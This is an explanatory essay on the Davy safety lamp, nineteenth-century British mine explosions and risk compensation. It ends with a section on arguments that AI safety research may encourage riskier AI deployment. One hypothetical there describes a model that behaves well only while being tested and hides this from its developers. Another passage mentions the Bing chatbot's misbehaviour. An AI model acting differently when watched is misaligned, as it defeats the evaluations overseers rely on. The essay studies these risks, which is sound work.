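# The Davy lamp, mining deaths and the argument that AI safety work leads to riskier deployment

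## How the safety lamp worked and what was hoped of it

The Davy lamp is an oil lamp with a cylinder of fine wire gauze around its flame. The English chemist Humphry Davy devised it in late 1815 to give coal miners light in places where flammable gas seeped from the coal. Collieries adopted it within months, and many people expected it to end gas explosions underground. Explosions continued, and parliamentary committees and later historians asked why. The lamp may not have worked as well as Davy believed. Or it may have worked well enough that owners and miners went into places they would otherwise have left alone. People now raise a similar worry about research meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe.

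### Firedamp and the Felling explosion

The gas that miners called firedamp is mostly methane. In *On the Fire-Damp of Coal Mines*, which he read to the Royal Society in November 1815, Davy noted that freshly broken coal gives off a little of it, but that the main sources were "blowers", cracks in the rock that could pour out gas for years. Deeper mines generally had more. Firedamp explodes only when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 per cent of a mixture with air, according to Edwards in *The Miners' Safety Lamp*. Davy got his loudest explosions from one part of gas to seven or eight of air. At one part to fifteen, the mixture did not explode, but a candle burned in it with a much bigger flame.

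The gas is also rather hard to light. Davy could not ignite it with red-hot iron or glowing charcoal. But a naked flame lit it easily, and miners worked by candlelight. The usual substitute in gassy places was the steel mill, a wheel that struck sparks from a flint. Someone had to turn it by hand, and even the sparks were not entirely safe.

The main defence was ventilation. At Felling colliery, near Gateshead, a furnace at one shaft drew fresh air down the other and through the workings, along a route set by brick walls and by wooden doors that small boys opened and shut. John Hodgson, the local clergyman, wrote in *An Account of the Accident* that the workmen thought the mine a model for the purity of its air. He explained that if a door stayed open or a wall fell, the current missed part of the mine, and firedamp collected there until someone cleared it or a candle lit it. On 25 May 1812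 an explosion at Felling killed 92 men and boys, the youngest eight years old. Nobody established what had lit the gas. Hodgson observed that the worst harm in such explosions often comes after the blast, which wrecks the doors and walls that steer the air and leaves the survivors to suffocate.

Ruston recounts in *Humphry Davy in 1816* that Hodgson publicised the disaster against the coal owners' wishes, hoping to interest scientific men in the problem. A society for preventing mine accidents formed at Sunderland in 1813, and in the summer of 1815 it approached Davy, then probably the best-known chemist in Britain. He toured the coalfield that August and talked to John Buddle, who managed Wallsend colliery. He came away convinced that ventilation could do little more to prevent explosions and that the solution had to be a safe light. Later inquiries judged the same coalfield's ventilation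 poor, so his conclusion was more doubtful than he thought.

### How gauze holds back a flame

Working in London with his assistant Michael Faraday, Davy first found that an explosion would not travel down a metal tube if the bore was narrow enough, about a seventh of an inch in one set of trials. Flame passed more readily through glass tubes of the same width. Because metal conducts heat better than glass, he suspected that the metal tubes stopped the flame by cooling it. He then found that fine wire gauze stopped explosions too. Thomas (2015), in *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world*, estimates that Davy needed only about two weeks to get from samples of firedamp to a workable principle.

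In the finished lamp, air and firedamp enter through the mesh and burn around the wick. The burning gas spreads outwards to the mesh, where the metal around each small hole draws off heat as the gas passes through. The gas is still hot when it comes out, but not hot enough to light the firedamp outside, so the fire stays in the lamp. Smaller holes and thicker wire cool the gas more. It also helps that firedamp is harder to ignite than hydrogen. Davy explained in *Some Researches on Flame* (January 1817) that stopping a hydrogen flame takes a much finer mesh. The coarsest gauze that he at first thought perfectly safe had 625 holes to the square inch, or 25 along each inch.

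Davy's first lamps, of November 1815, went out in explosive air. He intended this, writing that a proper light "should oblige the miners to retire till the workings were properly cleared". By 11 January 1816, in *An Account of an Invention for Giving Light in Explosive Mixtures*, he was describing a gauze lamp that kept burning in any explosive mixture, fed by the firedamp itself. This was plainly better than darkness for a man caught in a sudden rush of gas, but it also let men stay and work in explosive air that the earlier lamps had forced them to leave.

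The lamp's flame warned miners of dangerous air. A little firedamp made it taller and tinged it blue. At one part of gas to twelve of air, Davy could see the wick's flame inside a larger flame of burning gas. At one part to seven, the wick's flame disappeared and fire filled the whole cylinder. Air short of oxygen put the lamp out. Adams, in *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp*, calls the safety lamp "first and foremost a methane detector", and pit officials kept carrying one to detect gas long after collieries had electric light.

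On 9 January 1816 Hodgson and several others took the new lamps down Hebburn colliery, in his own parish, for their first trial underground. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015) describes the trial as entirely successful. Buddle soon tried a lamp at Wallsend. He watched the gauze glow red in the gas and told the men around him, "we have at last subdued this monster".

George Stephenson, the self-taught engineer of Killingworth colliery who later became famous for building railways, tested his own safety lamp in October 1815. It fed air to the flame through small openings. He and Davy argued bitterly over who had been first. Stephenson's "Geordie" lamp had a glass chimney around the flame and stayed popular in the north-east. According to the Science Museum Group's *Stephenson's Safety Lamp, 1839-1857*, it was reputed to be safer than the Davy lamp but needed more careful cleaning.

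### What people expected of it

Expectations were very high. Davy wrote in January 1816 that a collier needed only a small wire cage, costing a few pence, to be safe. A year later he reported that hundreds of miners had used the lamp for ten months in the most dangerous pits in Britain without an accident. A correspondent of the *Cumberland Pacquet* at Whitehaven, on the Cumberland coast, wrote in April 1816 that the lamp "offers absolute security to the miner", and predicted that the lamp and the pits' excellent ventilation would together end explosions there. There were later explosions in those same pits.

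In a letter to Davy of June 1816, which Thomas quotes, Buddle also praised the lamp as an invention "calculated to prolong our supply of mineral coal", a benefit he thought too obvious to need arguing. So from its first months in use, at least one of the men who ran the mines valued the lamp both for saving lives and for helping to bring up more coal, some of which lay where the gas was.

### How the lamp failed

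The gauze protected a miner only while it was whole. Davy drilled one hole, less than an eighth of an inch wide, in the metal ring at the base of a lamp, and the flame shot through it and lit the gas outside. In wet pits the wire rusted. *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility*, a leaflet for colliers printed by the Royal Commission on Children in the Mines in 1842, warned that with any hole wider than a twenty-fourth of an inch a man might as well carry a naked candle. The Shropshire Caving & Mining Club's *Wallsend Colliery Explosion* reprints an account of an explosion caused by burst gauze in August 1818. Two men and two boys were working at Wallsend in an explosive mixture. One of the men put out his lamp while trimming it and sent a boy to relight it in a safe part of the mine. The boy fell while hurrying back, the corner of an iron rail plate burst the gauze, and the explosion killed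 all four.

Heat also weakened the gauze's protection, because hot wire cools a flame less than cold wire does. Davy reported in *Farther Experiments on the Combustion of Explosive Mixtures Confined by Wire-Gauze* that gauze with 14 holes to the inch held until it glowed strongly red, then let the explosion through. Gauze with 24 holes to the inch held for a quarter of an hour of continuous flame, even with part of the gauze red hot and bellows forcing gas through. Davy concluded that lamps with the finer mesh had a good margin of safety.

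Moving air reduced that margin. A draught brings more gas to the flame and presses the flame against one side of the gauze. According to Thomas, this became dangerous when the current reached six to seven feet per second. A man walking at three miles an hour covers more than four feet per second, so walking into a gentle ventilating current could bring the air passing his lamp up to that speed. A stronger current clears gas from a mine, but it also makes an unshielded lamp less safe in whatever gas remains.

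Davy knew of the danger and tested it in September 1816 by holding lamps in a violent jet of firedamp from a blower. The common single-gauze lamp, fixed at the hottest point, grew so hot that its iron wire began to burn with sparks, and the explosion passed through the gauze. Lamps with two layers of gauze did not let it through. In his 1825 book, *On the Safety Lamp for Preventing Explosions in Mines*, Davy wrote that this failure could "perhaps never happen in a colliery", but he recommended metal screens or double gauze wherever gas moved quickly. He advised that a miner with only the common lamp could turn his back to the current and shield the gauze with his body, though this depended on the miner noticing the danger in time.

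The lamp also gave poor light, even when clean and new, and many miners preferred candles. As early as July 1816, J. Peile, a colliery official at Whitehaven, told Davy in a letter that Davy printed that the men used their lamps on first entering a working and, once satisfied that it was safe, "occasionally resort to candles afterwards". A writer in *The Engineer*, whose piece is preserved in the magazine's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety*, pointed out that most pit accidents were falls of the pit wall, and that a man who could not see well was in more danger from them. A count of deaths from explosions would not include deaths from these falls.

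### How a safeguard can cost lives

The burst gauze at Wallsend was a failure of the device, and a stronger lamp would have held. Even with sound gauze, the lamp could also lead to deaths by changing how people behaved.

Risk compensation means using a thing more dangerously because it has become safer. This may cancel part of the safety gain, all of it, or more than all of it. Suppose a lamp halves the chance of an explosion in each gassy working. If owners then open twice as many gassy workings, they can expect as many explosions as before, and if they open three times as many, they can expect more. Buddle thought something like this had happened. *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* records that he told the House of Lords in 1829 that the lamp had prevented accidents, but that average loss of life over 34 years had stayed about the same. He attributed this to the mines the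 lamp had made it possible to work. An owner may know exactly how dangerous a seam is and still open it, because the lamp reduces the danger to a level he will accept.

Crowding out means neglecting one safeguard because another is available. A Commons select committee concluded in 1852 that mine managers had neglected ventilation because they relied too heavily on the lamp. A miner with a perfect lamp who worked only in the same places as before could still be in more danger, because the air around him had got worse.

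False reliance means trusting a safeguard more than its performance warrants. A miner showed false reliance if he walked into a strong current of gas with a single-gauze lamp, believing the gauze would stop any flame. A Commons committee of 1835 blamed some disasters on "a false reliance upon [the lamp's] merits". Better information can cure false reliance, but it does much less about risk compensation, where the mine owner may already know the facts.

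One accident could involve several of these. The four at Wallsend died because a gauze broke, but they were also working in an explosive mixture, which no one would have attempted by candlelight. A list of the dead does not show how much of the blame belongs to the broken wire and how much to the decision to work there.

The number of deaths can also rise while the death rate, measured per worker or per ton of coal, falls. In an invented coalfield before the lamp, 1,000 miners raise 200,000 tons a year and explosions kill 10 of them. After the lamp, owners open deeper seams, and 3,000 miners raise 750,000 tons a year while explosions kill 18. Deaths have risen by 80 per cent, but the rate per thousand miners has dropped from 10 to 6, and the rate per million tons from 50 to 24. One person could correctly say that more deaths followed the lamp, and another that mining became safer. Neither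 the count nor the rate shows what would have happened without the lamp, which one needs to know before blaming or crediting it.

The argument about AI parallels this history. Safety research may make AI systems safe enough, or make them seem safe enough, that developers build more powerful ones and deploy them in riskier settings than they otherwise would. If this effect is large enough, the research could increase the total harm from AI even though it makes each system safer.

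## Whether the lamp led to more deaths in British coal mines

### The seams that the lamp opened

The best evidence that the lamp led to deaths comes from John Buddle, who admired it. He told the Lords in 1829 that average loss of life had stayed about the same because the lamp had allowed work in more dangerous mines, which without it "could not now have been in existence at all". Owners had opened new collieries and reopened old ones, and some of the best coal came from them. Boyd's 1879 history, *Coal Mines Inspection*, adds that the lamp let men remove pillars, the blocks of coal left standing to hold up the roof. Boyd also says that Buddle reported a "greater" loss of life since the lamp, but in his printed evidence Buddle said it was "nearly about the same".

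Others agreed that gas had kept miners out of a lot of coal. Samuel Smiles, the Victorian biographer of engineers, wrote in *Lives of George and Robert Stephenson* that owners had abandoned some gassy pits altogether before the lamp, and that miners working by the old lights could get no more than a third of the coal. In Lancashire, the colliers' leaflet from the Royal Commission on Children in the Mines described gas as having been an "almost insurmountable obstacle" to many local collieries.

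The worst single case was an explosion at Wallsend in 1835, which killed 102 men and boys. Sykes, in *An account of the dreadful explosion in Wallsend Colliery*, dates it to 18 June. The men were working the Bensham seam, which Buddle described at the inquest as dangerous and workable only with the Davy lamp. The coroner mentioned an explosion in 1821 that had killed 52 people, but he told the jury that it was not for them to decide whether work in the seam should continue. Two years later another explosion at Wallsend killed eleven more.

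If Buddle was right about the Bensham seam, those 102 people were in it because of the lamp. But the lamp was also preventing explosions elsewhere, so this does not show that it raised deaths overall. At Whitehaven, firedamp explosions killed 137 people in the thirty years after the local newspaper's correspondent promised "absolute security". The promise was false, but without a comparable count for the thirty years before, it is impossible to tell whether the lamp made the pits safer or more dangerous.

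### Counting the dead

According to Boyd, the House of Commons committee of 1835 counted 447 deaths in the eighteen years before the lamp and 538 in the eighteen years after, a rise of 20 per cent. The committee attributed the rise to the industry producing more coal from larger workings and opening new seams with more gas in them. The lamp may well have led to the opening of those seams, as Buddle had said six years earlier. Still, the committee praised the lamp and thought that owners should compel its use in some mines that still relied on ordinary lights, so it is unlikely to have believed that the lamp was killing miners. Later accounts often cite Smiles for the claim that the committee found the lamp caused more accidents, but Smiles wrote of the increase in his own voice and said only that it had raised doubts about the lamp's safety.

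If deaths rose by 20 per cent while the workforce grew by more than that, the death rate fell. Boyd does not say which coalfields the two counts cover, and there are no good employment figures for the earlier period, so we can only make a rough estimate from coal output. Boyd puts British output at ten million tons in 1800 and fifteen million in 1816. If output kept growing at that pace, average output would have been nearly 60 per cent higher in the second eighteen years than in the first, and deaths per ton would have fallen by about a quarter.

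The number of miners may have grown more slowly than the tonnage. In 1829 Buddle estimated that the collieries of the Tyne and Wear employed about 21,000 people, above and below ground. If the deaths in the committee's figures all come from that coalfield, and 21,000 is a fair average for the years after the lamp, then deaths per worker rose only if the collieries employed more than about 17,400 people, on average, in the years before it. That is possible, but employment would then have grown rather slowly for a district that was opening and reopening pits.

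The death counts are poor. The committee admitted that it had "failed in obtaining accurate information" about deaths, and many counties sent it no returns. Before about 1814, coroners in the north-east also seldom held inquests on miners, and owners discouraged any inquiry. The Sunderland society that later approached Davy complained about this to the magistrates, and Boyd reports that inquests then became frequent. Deaths after the lamp were therefore more likely to be recorded than deaths before it, which would have raised the later count even if the actual number of deaths had not changed.

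In 1849 the inventor Goldsworthy Gurney sent the Lords a petition stating that explosions had killed 623 people in 1847 and 446 in 1848 (Hansard, *HL Deb 11 June 1849 vol 105 cc1328-36*). His figure for 1847 alone is higher than the committee's total for eighteen years. The industry had grown, and Gurney had a ventilation system to promote, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The committee had probably missed many deaths or counted only part of the country.

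The choice of starting date also matters. The Pitt Rivers Museum quotes Max Adams's figure of 558 deaths in major incidents in Northumberland and Durham between 1786 and 1815, or about 19 a year. The committee's count for the eighteen years before the lamp averages 25 a year. Using Adams's figure as the baseline makes the lamp look much more damaging, although his figure leaves out smaller accidents.

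The best evidence that the lamp did not lead to more deaths is the death rate in the north-east. According to James, the number of miners killed there per million tons of coal rose steeply up to 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards, and then declined gradually, apart from a jump in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell colliery in County Durham killed 95. This is what we would expect if the lamp worked, but it is not conclusive. A few disasters dominate any such series, and the years just before the lamp included Felling, so some of the fall may be a return to normal after a very bad run. Deaths per ton can also fall because each miner produces more coal, even if the risk to the miner stays the same. Still, the steep fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lamp made coal mining more dangerous in general.

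Historians have described the lamp as both a harm and a benefit to miners. A. L. Morton, in a 1938 passage reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry in the 19th Century (Classroom Activity)*, thought it perhaps the most striking case of capitalists turning a humanitarian's work to their own advantage. Adams used "Murder Lamp" in his title. James describes gains in both safety and output over the same decades. Their accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because James also accepts that the lamps allowed mining in deeper seams with more firedamp. Morton was also asking who profited from the lamp, while James's figures measure the harm to miners per ton of coal.

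On this evidence, the number of deaths probably rose somewhat, and the death rate probably fell. Whether more people died than would have died without the lamp is harder to judge, because it depends on what the owners would have done instead. If Buddle was right that they would have left the gassy seams alone, and deaths in the older mines would have continued at the old rate, then his flat average implies that the deaths in new seams roughly cancelled the lives that the lamp saved in old ones. On the same assumptions, the committee's figures, taken at face value, imply a net loss of about five lives a year, but better recording after 1814 could easily account for that difference. If some owners would have gone into the gassy seams anyway, with steel mills for light, then the lamp prevented many more deaths than it led to.

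### Air that nobody could have worked in by candlelight

Much of the criticism at the time was about ventilation. After an explosion killed 51 people at the St Hilda pit in South Shields in 1839, local gentlemen formed a committee that spent three years investigating mine accidents. According to The Spectator's 1843 review, *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines*, the committee concluded that managers had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" and had "comparatively neglected" ventilation, which it thought far more important.

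The committee blamed owners for saving money on shafts. One colliery had at least seventy miles of passages and only one shaft, less than fourteen feet across, to ventilate them. At another, the air was so bad that nobody could take a naked light more than a few yards from the bottom of the shaft that brought in fresh air. The committee could not measure the air current there in the usual way without risking an explosion. Nobody could have run that mine by candlelight, so there, at least, the lamp let managers put up with air that would once have stopped the work.

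Bad air also caused most of the deaths after an explosion, as Hodgson had noted. In an 1813 letter that Boyd summarises, Buddle estimated that fire caused only a quarter of the deaths. At Percy Main colliery, where strong stone walls had kept the air current going after a blast, 23 men suffered burns but nobody suffocated. A lamp could not help miners once the gas had exploded, so it could not prevent the deaths that any neglect of ventilation then caused.

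How much of this neglect did the lamp cause? According to Galloway's *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain*, only 5,000 cubic feet of air a minute went through Wallsend colliery in 1835, the year of its great explosion. Hetton colliery, in the same coalfield, had 96,300. Galloway also reports that 840 people died in the pits that Buddle, Wallsend's viewer (chief manager), supervised over his career.

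But Buddle's views on ventilation were older than the lamp. In 1813 he was using between 5,400 and 7,200 cubic feet of air a minute in gassy collieries, and he already believed that more powerful machinery would not help. At worst, the lamp allowed him to keep using an old standard in a more dangerous seam. Managers on the Wear also had the Davy lamp, but from about 1820 they greatly increased their air supply. They widened shafts, built bigger furnaces and split the current into several short routes, so that the same air no longer had to travel through the whole mine.

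There are also reasons to doubt Buddle's evidence on this point. In his 1825 book, Davy reported that Buddle blamed every accident since the lamp's introduction on careless workmen. Four years later, Buddle told the Lords that the dangerous seams were to blame. Both could be true of the same explosion, since a careless act does more harm where there is more gas. But he didn't blame the ventilation either time, and the ventilation was his own responsibility. Contrary to what he had told Davy, the South Shields committee found the officers and men watchful in almost every instance and wrote that "the fault is in the system".

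The Commons committee of 1852 went furthest in blaming reliance on the lamp for poor ventilation, but it deserves less weight than the South Shields inquiry. The committee sat for less than four weeks, and Galloway calls its investigation "very cursory". It recommended ventilating mines with steam jets and advised against fans. Experiments soon showed that furnaces worked better than steam jets, and fans eventually replaced most of the furnaces. Miners had made a simpler complaint in 1845, when 3,000 Durham colliers petitioned Parliament about bad ventilation and the many deaths it had caused (Hansard, *HC Deb 12 March 1845 vol 78 cc726-7*).

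Good ventilation did not prevent every explosion either. In the 1849 debate Lord Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor, told the Lords that an explosion had just killed 33 people at Hebburn, where Hodgson had first tried the gauze lamp. Brougham described the mine as one of the best naturally ventilated in the kingdom.

### Misplaced trust, faulty lamps and candles

The evidence that managers trusted the lamp too much is fairly good, but the evidence that miners did is weaker. The 1835 committee regretted that Davy had not made his warnings about the lamp more widely known. One witness with long experience of mines told a parliamentary committee that he had never heard the lamp could cause an explosion until Buddle mentioned it in the same room. The Spectator remarked that he could have found this in Davy's own writings. The 1835 committee blamed "false reliance" for some disasters, but this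 was partly a guess. It admitted that explosions had also happened where the lamp was used carefully, and that nobody had survived to explain them.

The lamp itself may have caused some of those explosions. Smiles reports that Jonathan Pereira, who tested lamps for the 1835 committee, called the Davy lamp "decidedly unsafe" in a current of explosive gas. Only one lamp, by Upton and Roberts, passed the committee's tests. Five years later, the South Shields committee found no northern mine that had adopted it. It went out when carried at walking pace, its glass smoked over, and a breath through the holes in its base could put it out. The South Shields committee thought that irritated miners would try dangerous things to keep it alight, and that it could become more dangerous than the common gauze lamp.

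In August 1857, gas burst out of the floor along fifty yards of the Oaks colliery in Barnsley, allowing a rare direct comparison of two safety lamps. The coal cutters' Stephenson lamps went out almost at once. The Davy lamps used by the men who moved the coal filled with flame and became red-hot, burning several men's hands. There was no explosion, though Smiles thought a strong draught would probably have caused one. Deaths from this kind of lamp failure are not evidence that a safer lamp would have led to more deaths.

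Many mines also kept using naked lights. Brougham complained in 1849 that, after long experience, it was "utterly impossible" to get workmen to use the safety lamp. People checking for gas with a naked flame caused two accidents in Cumberland pits, in 1838 and 1839. James recounts that when Faraday went down Haswell colliery after the explosion of 1844, he found he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder while a candle burned nearby. If a candle set off the gas, the lamp had not failed, and wider use of it might have saved the victims. But the lamp may still have contributed to such a death if the owner had opened the seam expecting everyone to use one.

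### The fall in death rates after 1850

Parliament did not ban all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground until 1842. The ban had some bearing on explosions, since in 1826 an eight-year-old had left a ventilation door open in Jarrow pit and the explosion that followed killed 34 people.

An Act of 1850 was the first to provide for proper inspection underground. It gave inspectors the power to enter mines and required owners to report fatal accidents within 24 hours, but at first there were only four inspectors for the whole country. Parliament renewed the Act in 1855, with general safety rules and twelve inspectors. An Act of 1860 required mines to have adequate ventilation at all times, and required an authorised person to examine and lock each safety lamp before use, to stop miners opening it. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley colliery in Northumberland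 and fell down the only shaft, and 204 people died. Parliament then required every colliery to have two separate ways out, and passed a much fuller Act in 1872.

Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* (2015), find that the British death rate from firedamp explosions declined steadily over this period and was close to zero by the late 1890s, when Britain was producing more than four times as much coal as in 1850. They attribute the decline mostly to better lamps, ventilation and explosives, and doubt that safety laws did much. The economist Jevons dated effective inspection from 1872, and by then the overall death rate in British mines had already fallen by more than half. The historian Oliver MacDonagh had argued instead that explosions declined because of closer inspection.

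Murray and Silvestre found statistical evidence that ventilation was important: deaths from firedamp fell as mines installed more fans. However, their data on fans come from France and Germany, so their argument for Britain rests mainly on timing. The effects of the law and the technology are also hard to separate, since British law required good ventilation from 1860 and an owner might have bought a fan to satisfy an inspector.

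The lamps changed little at first. Murray and Silvestre report that 60 per cent of the safety lamps in Britain in 1868 were still Davy lamps, 30 per cent were Stephenson's, and the rest were of a type that William Clanny, a Sunderland doctor, had first devised before Davy or Stephenson made theirs. Belgium had made a better lamp, which could withstand a slight breeze, compulsory in gassy mines. So most of the fall in the British death rate up to 1872 came before mines had replaced the early designs. That rate includes roof falls and shaft accidents, so it is only a rough guide to deaths from explosions. But ventilation had increased greatly by then. At Hetton the air supply doubled between 1835 and 1850, to 190,000 cubic feet a minute, and reached 450,000 within about another twelve years. The South Shields committee was probably right that more air would have saved many of the people who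 died while owners were relying on the lamp.

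## The argument that AI safety work can lead to riskier deployment

Buddle thought mine owners had opened dangerous seams because the lamp made the danger tolerable. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell used similar reasoning in a small mathematical model of an AI developer. No prominent writer on AI safety appears to have used the Davy lamp as an example, including Trammell, whose historical comparison is with aviation.

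### How safety work can lower the chance of survival

In the model, people outside the developer first do some amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. C = 0 is the most the developer can do without any risk of a catastrophe that wipes out humanity. Beyond that point, humanity's chance of survival is e^(−C/S), so greater capability or wider deployment lowers the chance and more safety work raises it. Trammell leaves out any safety work by the developer itself, so outside work cannot crowd it out in the model.

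The developer gets a utility of zero if the catastrophe happens and C + k if it doesn't, where k is how much better the developer considers life without risky AI than the catastrophe. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so each additional unit of C adds one unit of utility. The developer's expected utility is therefore e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

A small increase in capability raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer does best by expanding until these rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, any increase in capability lowers the expected payoff, so the developer stays at zero. Once S exceeds k, the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises if k is positive.

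The table shows what happens when k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival, no limit | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

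Suppose safety work doubles from 2 to 4. If the developer left capability at 1, the chance of survival would rise from 0.61 to 0.78. Instead, the developer triples capability and the chance falls to 0.47. Capability more than doubles because C + k has to double and k does not change. If k were zero, capability would exactly double and the chance of survival would stay at about 0.37 however much safety work anyone did. Safety work would raise the chance of survival only if k were negative, meaning the developer thought life without AI was worse than the catastrophe. Trammell considers a positive k the most plausible case.

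The first step away from C = 0 is like opening the Bensham seam, which could not kill any miners while it stayed closed. Trammell similarly argues that if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

But flying did become much safer once it was common, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly, which might have saved passengers a little money and a few minutes. The limit of 3 in the table has the same effect. The developer reaches it at S = 4, and after that more safety work makes the same system safer. The recovery is slow, though, and S has to reach about 300 before the chance of survival is back to 99 per cent. Trammell also thinks a hard limit is unrealistic, and expects developers would always respond at least a little.

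Safety work also lowers the chance of survival under another formula Trammell considers, 1 − C²/S, in which the first small increases in capability carry almost no risk. With k = 1, the developer never keeps capability at zero, so nothing in this version corresponds to the sudden opening of a closed seam. Survival falls gradually, from 0.89 at S = 1 to 0.78 at S = 8.

The effect on deployment depends on the kind of safety work. In the main model, safety work encourages developers to choose more capability because they can now have more of it at the same risk. Work that mostly helps at low levels of capability would not do this, because making a modest system safer when the developer was going to release it anyway gives the developer little reason to release a more dangerous one. Trammell suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements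 of its answers, might encourage riskier releases. RLHF makes models more reliable, and so may make companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. This reasoning assumes that fear of catastrophe is holding developers back, which critics of the argument doubt.

### Safe enough for the developer but not for society

Trammell's developer is better off by its own standards even as the probability of survival falls. With k = 1, its expected utility rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.21 at S = 2 and 1.89 at S = 4. It accepts a greater risk in exchange for benefits it values. Anyone who shared its values would also think the exchange worthwhile, so anyone who claims that the safety work did harm has to say whose interests it harmed.

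*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) uses the term "dangerous valley" to explain how safety research can do harm. A developer receives much of the profit from deploying an AI system but bears only part of the harm if it goes wrong. Even a selfish developer won't deploy a very unsafe system, and deploying a very safe one is good for nearly everyone. In between, a system may be safe enough for the developer to gain from deploying it but not safe enough for society to gain. Research that makes a system only this safe does harm, because it gives the developer a reason to deploy it.

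Trammell's numbers can produce such a valley. Suppose society gets the same benefit from capability as the developer but has more to lose, so that its k is 3 while the developer's is still 1. Without deployment, society's expected utility is 3. It drops to 2.43 at S = 2 and is 2.83 at S = 4. With capability limited to 3, it reaches 4.12 at S = 8, which leaves society better off than if nobody had done any safety work.

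Guest and colleagues describe this as an example of risk compensation. Their version can arise from a single decision about whether to deploy a finished system, even if the developer builds nothing more powerful and isn't mistaken about the risk. The same problem can arise earlier, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a model, and it also applies to regulators if they accept more risk than is good for the public. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that a regulator could block deployments that a developer would choose for itself. They still expect that supporting alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, will be very beneficial overall if people take precautions against such problems.

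### Dangers that leaders cannot see

Guest and colleagues assume in their valley example that the developer judges the risk fairly accurately. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, argued that leaders may miss some dangers. Company leaders and policymakers can understand a "legible" problem, so they are unlikely to allow deployment while it looks unsolved. But these leaders may well allow deployment of a system that still has an "illegible" problem, which is obscure or falls in a common blind spot.

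A company might be holding back a model because it readily explains how to make a dangerous virus. The model may also have learned to behave well only when it is being tested, without the company's leaders knowing. If researchers stop the model from explaining how to make the virus, they make it safer in one respect but also remove the reason for holding it back. The company would then release it sooner, leaving less time for anyone to discover the deceptive behaviour.

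Wei Dai concluded that, for preventing existential catastrophe, work on highly visible problems has low or negative value, while making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. This argument is more pessimistic than Trammell's in one way. In the limited version of Trammell's model, enough safety work eventually brings the chance of survival back up, but solving visible problems cannot do this if the catastrophe would come from a hidden one.

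Wei Dai also considered a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had defended work on RLHF. The counterargument is that researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can align much more capable ones, so work on visible problems can build the skills for harder ones. Wei Dai questioned how far the harder problems depend on the easier ones, and asked whether some less visible problems would still be better to work on. Christiano's point seems strong where the harder problems do depend on the easier ones, because extra time is of little use to researchers who don't yet know how to start on the harder problems.

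One commenter distrusted any argument against doing something good because other people will respond badly to it. Someone replied that this reasoning would also excuse research on making AI more capable, since a more capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. That reply seems right, but whether other people will respond badly depends on the case, and several commenters doubted that company leaders were waiting for even the visible problems to be solved before deploying their AI.

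Guest and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2023 about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, whose misbehaviour had attracted wide attention that year. They thought Microsoft could have used RLHF to make it behave better, but that not doing so may have been good for the world. The chatbot did little harm and made more people aware of the alignment problem. If RLHF had fixed it, that success might have led to false reliance, with people assuming the technique would also work on far more capable systems when it might not.

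### Failures that come later and do more damage

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety* that safety work could make things worse even if nobody took more risks because of it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. It would be kinder to refuse, because she would then break a few bones instead of dying.

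Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen, by which they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things are expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't think the argument applies to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't obviously make them more dangerous over time.

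In Trammell's model, safety work changes the probability of a catastrophe, whereas here the failure is certain and safety work changes only when it happens and how bad it is. That certainty is the hardest premise to accept. Cappelen and colleagues defend it on the grounds that safety measures depend on fallible people and that near-perfect safety takes much more precise control than doing damage. These are good reasons to expect failures over a long period, but they don't show that one is certain. If a safety measure made a failure 10 per cent worse but had a one in five chance of preventing it, the expected harm would fall by 12 per cent.

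Failures after the first also matter. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, although this makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly. They reply that losing the village might have led people to protect the town. An early AI accident might similarly lead to precautions that prevent a larger one, so the argument depends a good deal on how much people would learn from small disasters.

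They also suggest that safety work could bring catastrophe forward. AI that seems safe attracts more funding, which speeds up work on more dangerous AI. This is much closer to risk compensation than the climber example is, because it depends on investors responding to the apparent safety. It also brings catastrophe forward, whereas the climber's chalk delays the fall.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper *AI safety a climb to Armageddon* objected that it overlooked pausing AI development, which the commenter considered the main safety measure people were arguing for. The paper's argument has little force against a pause. If AI stops getting more powerful, a later failure need not be worse, just as a climber who stays at four feet won't fall any farther by slipping later.

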